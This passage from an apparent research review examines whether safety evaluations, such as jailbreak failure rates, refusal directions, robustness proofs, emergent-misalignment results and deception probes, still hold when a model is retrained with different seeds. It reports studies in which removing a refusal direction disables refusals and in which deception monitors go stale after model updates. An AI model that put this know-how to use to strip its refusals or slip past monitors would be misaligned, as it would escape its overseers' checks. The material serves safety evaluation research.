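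Until about step 200, a feature's purity did not predict its final purity. The correlation began to rise around step 261, where Yang places the bifurcation. By step 1,000, or 5% of training, the rank correlation with final purity was 0.41. The highest-ranked tenth of features at that step finished with an average purity of 0.82, and the lowest tenth with 0.47. Choosing features early helps less than comparing 0.82 with the chance level of 0.22 suggests, because the average for all active features in one of the runs was 0.58.

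Rankings remained positively correlated in dictionaries of 256 to 8,192 features and in a second type of SAE. But a correlation of 0.41 means early rank accounts for only about 17% of the variation in final rank. The correlation reached 0.88 halfway through training, so much of the order was still changing after the first 5%.

The purity score also does not record which part of speech a feature responds to, so a feature that switched from nouns to verbs could keep the same score. Yang followed features through the training of a single SAE and did not match them between SAEs with different seeds, so the result does not predict which features a second SAE would learn. It also does not predict which mechanism a language model will adopt, because the language model did not change during the experiment.

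### Generalization that arrives late

Some choices come long after a network appears to have finished learning. In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples and then, much later, suddenly begins to generalize. Yang trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, using 30% of the possible sums. It had memorized them by about step 250, but its accuracy on the remaining sums stayed near chance for thousands of steps. The delay depended heavily on weight decay:

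| Weight decay | Step at which the network generalized, average of three runs |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8,900 |
| 0.5 | 22,433 |
| 0.3 | 38,150 |
| 0.2 | 88,033 |
| 0.1 | 147,167 |
| 0 | Not within 50,000 steps |

Yang fitted a curve in which the delay is proportional to the weight decay raised to the power −1.23, so halving the weight decay makes the delay about 2.3 times as long. The curve underestimates the delay by about a quarter at a weight decay of 0.2. The runs without weight decay lasted 50,000 steps, which is less than the delay at 0.1 or 0.2, so they don't show that such a network would never generalize. The amount of data also mattered, and with half of the possible sums and a weight decay of 1.0, the network generalized after about 1,250 steps.

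The probe crossed its threshold within about 60 steps in every run, including those that never generalized. Yang's explanation is that the symmetric state becomes unstable almost at once, but the network stays near it until weight decay drives it away. In the two-weight network, weight decay instead slows the escape. The effects may differ because a network that has memorized its examples already has a low loss, so weight decay is the main force still changing its weights.

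He and colleagues explain the delay using the network's own weights. In their account, the network first memorizes the examples using frequencies mixed with noise. Weight decay then removes the noise and leaves the clean frequencies needed for sums the network has not seen. This explanation is more direct than one based on a threshold in a probe.

Under either explanation, an early checkpoint can be misleading. In the runs with a weight decay of 1.0, a checkpoint from step 5,000 would have almost perfect training accuracy but would not yet contain the network's final solution.

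### Giving each neuron a fixed identity

Instead of predicting the outcome, a developer can design the network so that different runs are more likely to make the same choice. Bürgin and colleagues studied layers whose weights have the form

W_eff = F + D ⊙ W,

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The trained weights W start differently in each run, but F and D are fixed and identical in all of them. A zero in D disables the corresponding trained weight, and F can supply a constant value in its place. Because each neuron has its own fixed part, swapping two neurons generally changes the function.

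Suppose a layer has two neurons with fixed parts (3, 0) and (0, 3), every entry of D is 1, and the task requires one neuron with weights (4, 0) and another with weights (0, 4). If each neuron takes the nearer target, its trained part has length 1, and the squared lengths add up to 2. If they take the opposite targets, each trained part has length 5, and the total is 50. Weight decay therefore favors the first arrangement in every run.

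Suppose the layer's two inputs are always equal. Then the fixed parts (3, 0) and (0, 3) have the same effect, and the same change would make either neuron compute a given function. Training therefore does not favor either arrangement, even though the architecture has no exact symmetry.

Bürgin and colleagues found this problem in networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. Earlier work had proved that suitable patterns of zeros in D remove every reordering symmetry. But when F was zero, the barriers between runs were still high, and reordering the neurons lowered them about as well as in ordinary networks. One reason is that inputs are usually correlated, so a neuron can recover the information in a missing input from the others. Large fixed weights in F made the barriers low without reordering in fully connected networks, and helped somewhat in ResNets.

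The theory also predicts when fixed weights will fail. If the data vary in k dimensions and the layer has m neurons, the smallest distance between the neurons' fixed weights, measured along the directions in which the data vary, is at least √k · m^(−2/k), up to constant factors. For 64 neurons, this expression is 0.02 when k = 2, 1.0 when k = 8 and 4.4 when k = 32. With few dimensions, some neurons are almost indistinguishable. In tests on artificial data, averaging two independently trained networks lowered training accuracy by 46.4 percentage points when k = 2, 15.7 when k = 8 and 6.1 when k = 32. This trend matches the theory, although each figure comes from only two pairs of networks.

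Fixing neurons in this way requires the fixed weights to be large compared with the trained ones, but Bürgin and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network dominated by fixed weights cannot approximate certain functions well.

This method fixes neuron labels. It could in principle also influence which mechanism the network learns, because F might make the features of one solution easier to learn than those of another, much like the small bias h in the two-weight network. Bürgin and colleagues did not test this. Their analysis assumes that separate runs learn essentially the same features in a different order.

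### A preferred direction inside attention

An attention head compares a query vector q with a key vector k by their dot product, so rotating both in the same way changes nothing. Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, break this symmetry by adding an untrained bias b to every query:

(q + b)·k = q·k + b·k.

The new term b·k changes if q and k rotate but b does not. A fixed b would still allow rotations around its direction, so a new b is drawn for each training batch, with an average of 0.5 in every coordinate. A similar bias on the value vectors, which carry the information a head passes on, breaks a second rotation symmetry.

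The effect on performance depended on the optimizer. In GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, the best validation loss from two seeds fell from 3.93 to 3.35 with Energy Conserving Descent, a physics-based optimizer, but rose from 3.38 to 3.53 with AdamW. AdamW adjusts each coordinate separately, so its updates already depend on the choice of axes.

The bias can also give one direction the same meaning across runs, because a head pays more attention to tokens whose keys point along b. In all 12 models trained with Energy Conserving Descent, words that often begin a sentence, such as "Given", were more common among the tokens most aligned with b than among the least aligned. In 11 of the 12, corrupted characters and similar noise showed the opposite pattern. The models are variants built from only four seeds, so these counts are weaker evidence than 12 independent models would provide.

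This fixes part of the coordinate system but not the attention heads' labels, because every head's biases come from the same distribution and the heads remain interchangeable. Silverstein and colleagues pooled the tokens from all 144 heads before counting them, and did not compare circuits between runs. Accuracy on a set of logic puzzles changed by −8.3 to +21.4 percentage points, which gives reason to doubt that a shared direction led to uniform behavior.

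### Weight decay and steadier heads

Changing the optimizer is simpler than changing the architecture. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali and colleagues trained matching sets of models with the optimizer Adam and with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. AdamW made attention heads clearly more similar across seeds in models with 8 and 12 layers, and in all models without MLPs. The gains were small in two- and four-layer models with MLPs. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, usually stayed almost the same with AdamW.

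Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights tended to have less stable heads. AdamW did reduce the size of the heads' outputs, which fits this explanation. But smaller query and key weights also make attention more even, and two heads that spread their attention evenly look alike even if they otherwise differ. So the stability score could rise without the heads becoming more similar in function. Comparing the similarity of unrelated heads under each optimizer would help distinguish these explanations. The choice of optimizer had no major effect on the similarity of the residual stream.

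The result and *The Butterfly Effect* seem to conflict but may be compatible, because the two studies measured different things. Kwok and colleagues tested whether two copies of one network stay in the same region of weight space, and found that both Adam and weight decay made image classifiers more sensitive to small changes. Bali and colleagues looked for similar heads in independent runs. Weight decay could push copies farther apart in weight space but still lead them to similar attention patterns.

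AdamW does not assign a function to any particular head, so which head performs which function can still vary. Of the three methods, it is the most likely to affect the mechanism itself, but attention patterns alone cannot show that it does.

### Controlling the mechanism

There is better evidence that developers can influence which mechanism a network learns by changing which solutions are available or easy to reach. Examples are the attention setting in the clock and pizza networks and the extra hidden units in Arjevani and Field's ReLU networks. Researchers had already worked out the possible solutions for these small networks, but nobody has a comparable list for a large language model.

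A developer doesn't need such a list if every new model starts from the same pretrained checkpoint. This probably preserves much of the mechanism as well as the labels, which is consistent with Chang and colleagues' finding that models with the same pretraining fail on nearly the same jailbreak prompts. But the new models also inherit the checkpoint's flaws, and this approach doesn't help when the developer has to pretrain again. Reusing the seed isn't a reliable substitute because hardware rounding can still make the runs diverge.

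Branching could also show when a language model settles on a mechanism. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which a branch resumes from the saved weights and optimizer state but receives the remaining text in a different order. The order is arranged so that both copies have seen the same text by each evaluation. Researchers could branch a run at several points and disable the same attention heads in both finished copies. If the effects matched only in copies that branched after a certain step, the run had probably settled on that mechanism by then.

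## Do safety test results hold for a retrained model?

Developers run safety tests on a limited set of inputs and use the results to judge how the model will behave on others. Whether those results hold for a retrained model depends on how training runs differ. If separate runs differ only by a change of coordinates, the new model gives the same answers and every result carries over. If runs learn the same features and circuits, most results should carry over. But if they learn different mechanisms, two models can do equally well on ordinary text and fail on different unusual inputs, which are the kind of failures safety testers look for.

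### What the training data leave open

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but which the developer keeps back for testing. The developer cannot tell these models apart with such a test, so arbitrary choices such as the seed determine which one they get.

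Retraining a model with a different seed can change its answers to inputs unlike its training data. Suppose a model predicts y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₁ = x₂ = y in every training example. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit this data perfectly. Because the two inputs are always equal, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so w₁ − w₂ keeps its initial value. The trained model returns this difference when it receives x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. If the initial weights are drawn independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, the answers to this input have a standard deviation of 0.71 across seeds, although every trained model fits the training data perfectly.

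Real data more often constrain such a difference only weakly. Suppose the two inputs sometimes differ, the target is their average, and x₁ − x₂ is uncorrelated with x₁ + x₂. Training then corrects w₁ − w₂ at a rate proportional to the average square of x₁ − x₂. If this average is one hundredth of the average square of x₁ + x₂, the correction takes 100 times as long as learning w₁ + w₂, and training may stop before the correction is complete.

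D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification, which gives different runs different flaws, from a flaw in the data that affects every run. An example of a flaw in the data comes from a classifier trained on photographs in which doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions. Relying on the ink lowers the error on such photographs, so training favors this in every run, and testing one model would reveal the problem in all of them. To study underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues retrained models for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, and gave them stress tests, which use inputs designed to check one requirement. In all these applications, stress test results varied with choices, such as the seed, that hardly affected held-out performance.

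Tests of whether a language model refuses harmful requests are also stress tests. Safety training usually includes some jailbreak prompts, but it cannot cover every wording of a harmful request.

### Same data, different failures

The jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues covered 150 models with one billion parameters each, made using three pretraining seeds for each of 25 selections of data and two post-training seeds for each pretrained model. Every model answered each of the 3,212 prompts 20 times, and an automatic judge decided which answers were refusals. The failure rate on a prompt is the share of coherent answers that were not refusals.

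Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of this rate. If a model truly fails on a prompt half of the time, the measured rate is typically off by about 11 percentage points, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues corrected for this noise by dividing the raw correlation r between models A and B by their reliabilities:

corrected r = r / √(ρ_A ρ_B).

Chang and colleagues estimated a model's reliability ρ by correlating the failure rates from its odd-numbered answers with those from its even-numbered answers. Each half has only ten answers, so its failure rates are noisier than those from all 20. The formula ρ = 2h/(1 + h) converts the correlation h between the halves into the reliability of the full set. If h is 0.90 for each of two models, each has a reliability of 0.947, and a raw correlation of 0.77 between them is corrected to 0.81. To check the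 method, Chang and colleagues repeated the safety training of 12 models with the same seeds. The raw correlation between each model and its repeat averaged 0.945, and the corrected correlation averaged 0.9999.

The table gives the main results. The third column is based on the prompts on which one model failed at least 90% of the time, and gives the share on which the other model also failed that often. The last column is based on the 10% of prompts on which one model failed most often, and gives the other model's failure rate on them as a share of the first model's.

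| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Both fail at least 90% of the time | Relative failure rate on the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 91.9% |

Which prompts a model failed on therefore depended much more on the pretraining run than on the selection of data. The three correlations ranked in the same order for all 25 selections. Replacing the safety examples with others from public datasets barely changed the gap between models that shared a run and models that shared only data.

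A correlation of 0.811 is still high. One model's failure rates predict about 66% of the variation in the other's, compared with 97% for two models from the same run. On one model's worst tenth of prompts, a model from another run failed only about 7% less often. A weakness found in one model is therefore good evidence of a similar weakness in a retrained one.

Much of this agreement arises because the same prompts are difficult for all the models. Of the prompts, 1,212 combine one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 reusable wordings, called templates. Chang and colleagues estimated how hard each request was to refuse and how effective each template was, then subtracted both effects. Across 24 of the data selections, the average correlation between models from different runs fell to 0.42, while the correlation between models from the same run remained near 0.95. A retrained model mostly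 shares the original's general pattern of easy and hard prompts, and much less its response to a particular combination of request and template.

In the 12 models that Chang and colleagues studied most closely, the correlation between runs was higher on harmful requests without a jailbreak (0.892) than on jailbreak prompts (0.811). This difference would be expected from underspecification if safety training constrains responses to plain harmful requests more tightly than responses to jailbreak prompts.

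Rankings of attacks changed more than one might expect from the correlations. The most effective template was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in their post-training seed, but in 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs. Each template had only 5 to 24 prompts, so part of the change is noise, but that noise affects both percentages. When one template was 10 to 20 percentage points more effective than another, the order reversed in 2.2% of comparisons within a pretraining run and 25.3% of comparisons between runs. A developer who strengthens a model against the most effective template may find that a different one is most effective after retraining.

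### The particular run and the overall failure rate

Keeping the old seed would not preserve the old results, since models from reruns of the same seed correlated at only 0.844. Chang and colleagues also found that pairs of runs sharing only initial weights and pairs sharing only data order both correlated at 0.822, about the same as pairs sharing neither (0.823). The near-perfect agreement within a run therefore comes from sharing its trained weights. Initial weights mattered more in Tang and colleagues' experiments on subliminal learning, so the effect of initial weights may depend on the behavior.

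The failures were distinctive enough to identify a run. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs and, by comparing failure rates, found the other model from the same run every time. With 50 randomly chosen prompts, they found it in 98% of cases. The same method identified the selection of data for only 24 of 50 models.

The selection of data accounted for 49% of the variation in models' overall failure rates, and the pretraining run accounted for 32%. But with a second automatic judge, the data accounted for 23% and the run for 49%. Comparing two selections of data by the overall failure rate of one model each put them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged by the average of all six models for each selection.

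The main judge also counted many refusals as failures. Correcting for this with human labels lowered the average failure rate from 53% to 28%. The error does not fully explain the difference between runs, which also appeared when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. The correlation was 0.156 higher within a run than between runs in their labels, and 0.203 higher in the judge's.

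### How different runs refuse

Models from different training runs that fail on different prompts might refuse by different mechanisms, or they might share a mechanism that responds differently to particular prompts. Chang and colleagues investigated this in 12 models from three pretraining runs on the same data. For each model, they computed a refusal direction, the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. The average cosine between these directions was 0.947 within a run and −0.021 between runs, and no between-run pair had a cosine above 0.046 in absolute value.

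Refusal directions from different runs are almost perpendicular, but they have similar effects in their own models. Removing a model's own refusal direction raised its failure rate on plain harmful requests from 26% to 94% on average. Removing a direction taken from another run changed almost nothing. Chang and colleagues then fitted a rotation between the two models' activations on separate instructions and applied it to the other run's direction. Removing the rotated direction had, on average, 90% of the effect of removing the model's own. With a rotation fitted on mismatched prompts, the effect was only 4%.

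McCann recommended rotating steering vectors between seeds but did not report testing this, so this experiment supplies some of the missing evidence. Without rotation, McCann's vectors disrupted other seeds more than their own, while Chang and colleagues' directions had almost no effect. But McCann added vectors and measured any change in the model's predictions, whereas Chang and colleagues removed directions and counted only refusals.

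The experiment does not establish that the rotated direction is the same as the model's own direction. About half of the data used to fit the rotation came from formatting tokens that are identical in every prompt. Without these tokens, the cosine between the two directions fell from 0.92–0.96 to 0.12–0.30 for models from one of the three runs. A closer match also did not reliably produce a larger effect.

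Even if the runs share a mechanism, they may differ in how strongly each prompt activates it. To test this, Chang and colleagues measured how far each prompt's activation extended along the model's refusal direction. They then edited a model M so that its value for each prompt, relative to its own average and spread, matched that of a model O from another run. The edit used M's own direction and changed only one number per prompt. They calculated how much of the gap in behavior it closed:

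closure = [r(M′, O) − r(M, O)] / [r(M, T) − r(M, O)],

where r is the corrected correlation between failure rates, M′ is the edited model and T is another model from the same run as M. If the correlation with O rises from 0.82 to 0.90, and the correlation between M and T is 0.984, the closure is 0.08/0.164, or 49%.

The average over 12 pairs was also 49%. When Chang and colleagues assigned O's values to the wrong prompts, M became less like O, so the effect depended on giving each prompt its own value. About half of the difference in failures therefore follows from how strongly each prompt activates refusal. The rest is unexplained, and the experiment used only one selection of data.

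A change of coordinates cannot explain this difference, because a symmetry copy would have the same value for every prompt once aligned. These runs seem to refuse in a similar way but differ in how inputs trigger refusal. A finding about the effect of removing the refusal direction can therefore hold in a retrained model, after alignment, even though a list of the prompts it refuses does not.

### Why a proof does not carry over

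Formal verification can establish more than a test because it proves a statement about every input in a region. For an image classifier, the statement is usually that the label stays the same for every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most a small amount ε. A verifier proves this by using the network's weights to calculate limits on its outputs, so those limits no longer apply once retraining changes the weights.

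Suppose network A labels a number positive if it is above 0, and network B does so if it is above 0.05. Both label 0.1 and −0.1 correctly, so a test on these two examples would not distinguish them. But A's label for 0.1 stays the same under any change smaller than 0.1, while B's changes if the input falls by 0.05 or more. With ε = 0.07, the statement that no change of size ε or less alters this label is therefore true of A and false of B.

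A proof still holds for some other networks, including any symmetry copy of the original. It also holds for a new network if the verifier has shown that the correct label's score exceeds every other by at least m throughout the region, and each of the new network's scores differs from the old one by less than m/2 there. But showing that the scores stay this close would require another proof.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST from different seeds and stopped each one when it reached 99.4% accuracy. They then tried to verify each network's local robustness on the same 100 test images. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, but the share of images verified at ε = 0.007 averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

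The contrast is partly due to the choice of ε. The average success rate was 81.6% at ε = 0.006 and 22.3% at 0.008, so it fell by about 30 points for each increase of 0.001. A standard deviation of 28.9 points corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.001, or 14%, in the change that the networks can tolerate. Even this moderate difference can decide whether a network meets a fixed safety standard. The verifier also had a five-minute limit per image, so some networks may have scored lower because they were harder to verify.

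A second set of ten networks, which detected frost in images of Mars, varied less. The standard deviation in successful proofs was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on ε.

Choosing the seed with the most successful proofs is not a dependable solution. Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves and compared the networks' scores on each. For MNIST, the correlation was at least 0.966, so a network that did well on one half tended to do well on the other. For the Mars images, the correlation ranged from 0.311 to 0.834. The Mars networks differed less from one another, so with only 50 images in each half, chance probably had more influence on their ranking.

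### Repeating only the fine-tuning

Fine-tuning the same pretrained model again changes much less, but the size of a safety problem can still vary. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with one and seven billion parameters on two ordinary instruction datasets, using five seeds for each combination. They then counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the smaller model fulfilled 73% of them with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests.

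This was the widest gap among many combinations of model, dataset, training length and sampling method, so it overstates the usual effect of the seed. Some of it may also come from random sampling of the answers, which alone could produce an average gap of up to about 5 points between the highest and lowest of five such scores. The broader finding, that fine-tuning made the models more harmful, held in every case.

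In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, could lead it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for this effect in 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, with two seeds. An automatic judge scored the answers from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The table shows how much lower the average score was after fine-tuning on insecure code than on secure code, for the five models with a statistically significant effect on at least one seed. Asterisks mark the significant results.

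| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Counting significant results exaggerates the disagreement between seeds in Schreiber and Goldstein, who conclude that only two of the 12 models showed the effect consistently. With seed 100, an effect of 1.02 was significant for Qwen3-235B, but one of 0.99 was not for Llama. In all five models, insecure code lowered alignment with both seeds. The seeds differed more in the size of the effect, which about doubled for Llama and tripled for Qwen3-30B-Base. Two seeds are too few to estimate how much the size usually varies.

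The timing of misalignment also varied between seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping fine-tuning before misalignment appears, but for Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without a significant effect came at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer who stopped both runs at step 24 would have trained one of them for too long.

### Studies that change the data or the training settings

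Other work on emergent misalignment varies something other than the seed, so it is only indirect evidence about retraining. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of one model, each on a different kind of data: harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. They ranked 368 attention heads by their contribution to a direction associated with misalignment. Three heads were among the top five in all three models, and replacing each model's top five with the versions from before fine-tuning reduced harmful answers. But the models all started from the same pretrained weights, so corresponding heads kept the same numbers. After a new pretraining run, the corresponding heads could be elsewhere in the model.

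Details of the training data can strongly affect the result. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that a misaligned model seemed to recover almost immediately when they trained it on harmless answers. Those answers were longer than the harmful ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared once the lengths were similar. Changing how the learning rate varied during training had less effect in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026). At a similar or lower training loss, none of the schedules produced a clearly better-aligned model. The runs may have reached the same solution, or different solutions that were equally misaligned.

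A single misalignment score can also hide differences between models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behavior and found that models with similar overall rates could have very different mixes of these behaviors.

Two models with the same test results may respond differently to further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of one partly pretrained model, trained each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, and then gave them all the same instruction training. At that point, the copies refused harmful requests about equally often. Training them all on the same preferences between answers then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the copy trained on ordinary web text and by 24.0 points in the copy trained on text about safety.

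The 8.2-point difference had a standard deviation of only 0.9 across three seeds for the later stages, so variation between those seeds does not explain it. But all six copies came from one pretraining run, so the experiment does not show whether two separate runs on the same data would also diverge. If they did, a developer would have to test the finished model even if results matched at an early stage.

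### Detectors of deception

Some safety tests examine a model's activations. A developer can train a probe to detect deception or harmful requests and run it while people use the model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory, mostly left an existing probe's accuracy unchanged. Fine-tuning the model often lowered it, and some kinds of probe were seven times as fragile as others.

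A common measure of a probe's accuracy is the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random deceptive example higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as stale if its AUC falls by at least 0.05 after an update.

A new pretraining run is likely to cause more problems than these updates, which all start from the existing model. Refusal directions from different runs were almost perpendicular. If the same is true of deception, a probe that reads one direction would fail on the new model, and the developer would have to retrain the probe or fit an alignment map between the two models.

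Some evidence suggests that an alignment could work. *Rift* (2026) reports a deception probe trained on one model family and tested on others, using coordinates that do not depend on each model's own axes. The probe's AUC was between 0.87 and 0.98 for all six combinations of training and test family. Models from different families also start from different random weights, so the result is encouraging for retrained models. But the lies came from set prompt templates, and such lies may be easier to detect than deception that arises without instructions.

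Results can also vary because of the probe itself. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), a probe for instructed lies was perfectly accurate with three seeds, but the seeds appear to have changed only the probe's training, not the language model. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes trained in different ways. The choice of instructions that told the model to be honest or deceptive explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer explained 2.7%. If a probe performed worse on a retrained model, researchers would therefore need to rule out differences in how they had trained the probe.

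None of these studies tested a deception probe on the same model pretrained again from a new seed. Chang and colleagues have released the weights of their safety-trained models, so researchers could try this test on small models.

### Larger models

The direct evidence about refusals after a new pretraining run comes from models with at most one billion parameters. Chang and colleagues compared three model sizes trained on one selection of data. Sharing a run raised the correlation by 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. These results are not enough to establish a trend with model size. The smaller models also failed so often that their failure rates had less room to vary, which tends to lower the correlation between runs.

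Larger models might agree with each other more or less than smaller ones do. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the predictions of larger Pythia models converged faster late in training, which would favor closer agreement. But a model with stronger safety training may fail mainly on rare inputs, where they found more disagreement. Chang and colleagues left out the reinforcement learning stages that many developers use, so their results may not apply to models trained that way.

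A larger experiment would take a lot of computing time but is possible. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project that pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models, changing only the seed for the initial weights. Each run took about 15,000 GPU-hours, so three such runs would need about 45,000 before any safety training or testing.

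## What must be checked again after retraining

Few developers can afford to train a large model several times to see which test results change, so they have to decide which earlier findings to rely on. This decision depends on whether a finding is about one trained model, the procedure that produced it, or a family of models.

### Claims about weights, procedures and families

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an artifact, which is one trained model, from the procedure that created it, which includes the architecture, training data, loss function and method of choosing initial weights. Much research on language models relies on a few publicly released models, so it is often unclear whether the findings hold for other models trained by the same procedure. Sellam and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used language model, 25 more times with different initial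 weights and data orders. On most tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of the new models, but it beat all of them at recognizing duplicate questions and did worse than they did at answering questions about a passage. Small differences in the training setup may explain part of this, so even a close reproduction of a procedure can differ from the original in ways that affect the results.

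| What the claim is about | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One set of weights | This model refuses 97% of requests of this type | Tests on this model |
| A training procedure | Models trained in this way refuse about 97% of such requests | Tests on several independent runs |
| A model family | Models of this design refuse in the same way at every size | Several runs at each of several sizes, and a reason to expect the pattern to continue |

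A claim about one set of weights, such as a formal proof of robustness, needs no evidence from other models, but it must be checked again when the weights change. A claim about a training procedure predicts the results of the next run, with a margin of error that researchers can calculate. They can't calculate one in the same way for a claim about a model family, because they choose which sizes to train instead of drawing them at random.

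*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two kinds of claim that researchers often confuse. Data attribution methods try to identify the training examples responsible for a behavior. Some estimate what would happen if someone reshuffled the data and trained again, while others estimate how much each example influenced one finished model. The answers can differ because examples seen late in training have more influence.

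### Why more prompts cannot replace more runs

Suppose a developer wants to know how often models from a certain procedure fail a safety test. The developer trains n models, gives them N test prompts in total, divided equally, and averages the results. The variance of this estimate is

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/N,

where σ_b² is the variance of the true failure rate between runs and σ_w² is the variance of a single test result within a run. More prompts reduce only the second term.

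For example, if the failure rate averages 30% across runs, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a single pass-or-fail result has a variance of about 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

| Runs | Prompts per run | Total prompts | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1.6 |

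With only one run, using 100 times as many prompts barely improves the estimate, whereas dividing the original 1,000 prompts among ten runs cuts the error by more than half. A developer with a single run also cannot estimate σ_b, and so cannot tell how far off the estimate might be.

The formula assumes that each model gets its own random prompts, but developers usually give every model the same ones. If those prompts are unusually hard, all the models look worse, and training more models will not correct the error. Sellam and colleagues account for this with the Multi-Bootstrap, which randomly samples both the runs and the test examples, with replacement, and recalculates the average. The spread of the averages over many repetitions shows the uncertainty from both sources.

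Testing whether a change, such as a new safety method, improves a model takes fewer runs if the versions with and without the change start from the same pretrained models, as Sellam and colleagues recommend. Suppose each version's failure rate has a standard deviation of 5 points across runs, and the two rates have a correlation of 0.9. The difference between paired versions then has a variance of 25 + 25 − 2 × 0.9 × 25 = 5, compared with 50 for versions from unrelated runs. Pairing therefore gives the same precision with a tenth as many runs, apart from the error due to the limited number of prompts.

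### What it means if every run has a property

Researchers sometimes find the same circuit or behavior in every model they train. If a share p of the procedure's possible runs lacks the property, the chance that n independent runs all have it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the largest share that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

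If a property appears in every run tested, the share of all runs that lack it could still be as high as 63% after three runs, 26% after ten and 5% after 59, at 95% confidence. The same formula limits how common a property can be if it appears in none of them. None of the 50 networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on the group S5 learned the 6 × 6 representation, so at the same confidence, at most 5.8% of such runs would learn it.

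The formula also shows that a thorough test of one model provides little evidence about the next. If a model passes 10,000 randomly chosen prompts without a failure, its failure rate on prompts of that kind is at most 0.03%. But the test covers only one training run, so up to 95% of other runs could fail it. Other knowledge, such as the reasons for expecting an induction circuit in every language model, can justify more confidence.

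The limit applies only if the runs are independent draws from one procedure, and this can fail in several ways:

- Ten fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model count as a single run for anything that pretraining determines. In the jailbreak study by Chang and colleagues, such copies failed on nearly the same prompts.
- If a developer discards runs whose loss spiked, the limit describes only the runs that survive this selection.
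- If the developer updates the data or changes the learning rate, the next model comes from a different procedure. Developers often make such changes when they retrain, so the statistical limit alone rarely settles what a new model will do.

### Three strategies and their costs

The most direct strategy is to test every new model afresh, which takes little compute compared with pretraining. The jailbreak prompts in Chang and colleagues' study, for instance, required 64,240 answers per model. The main weakness is that a test covers only the kinds of input it includes, so it can miss failures that nobody thought to look for.

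Testing the new model only on prompts the old one failed saves time, but it makes the new model look safer than it is because it leaves out prompts that only the new model fails. Even the old model would usually do better on a second attempt, since it failed some of those prompts partly by chance. Chang and colleagues avoided this second problem by using half of a model's answers to select its worst prompts and the other half to score it.

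Another strategy is to study a procedure by training many small models and argue that the results also hold for larger ones. Each of Sellam and colleagues' runs took about 1,728 hours on TPUs, Google's specialized chips, so the 59 runs needed to lower the limit to 5% would take about 102,000 TPU-hours. Training 59 models with 7 billion parameters, at 15,000 GPU-hours each, would take 885,000 GPU-hours.

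This strategy fails if a problem appears only in larger models. In PolyPythias, training failed in two of the ten runs at the largest size, but none of the 40 runs at the four smaller sizes failed this way. If all the runs had come from the same procedure, those 40 would have suggested a failure rate of at most about 7%, well below the 20% seen at the largest size. If size made no difference, the chance that both failures would occur at the largest size would be only about 4%.

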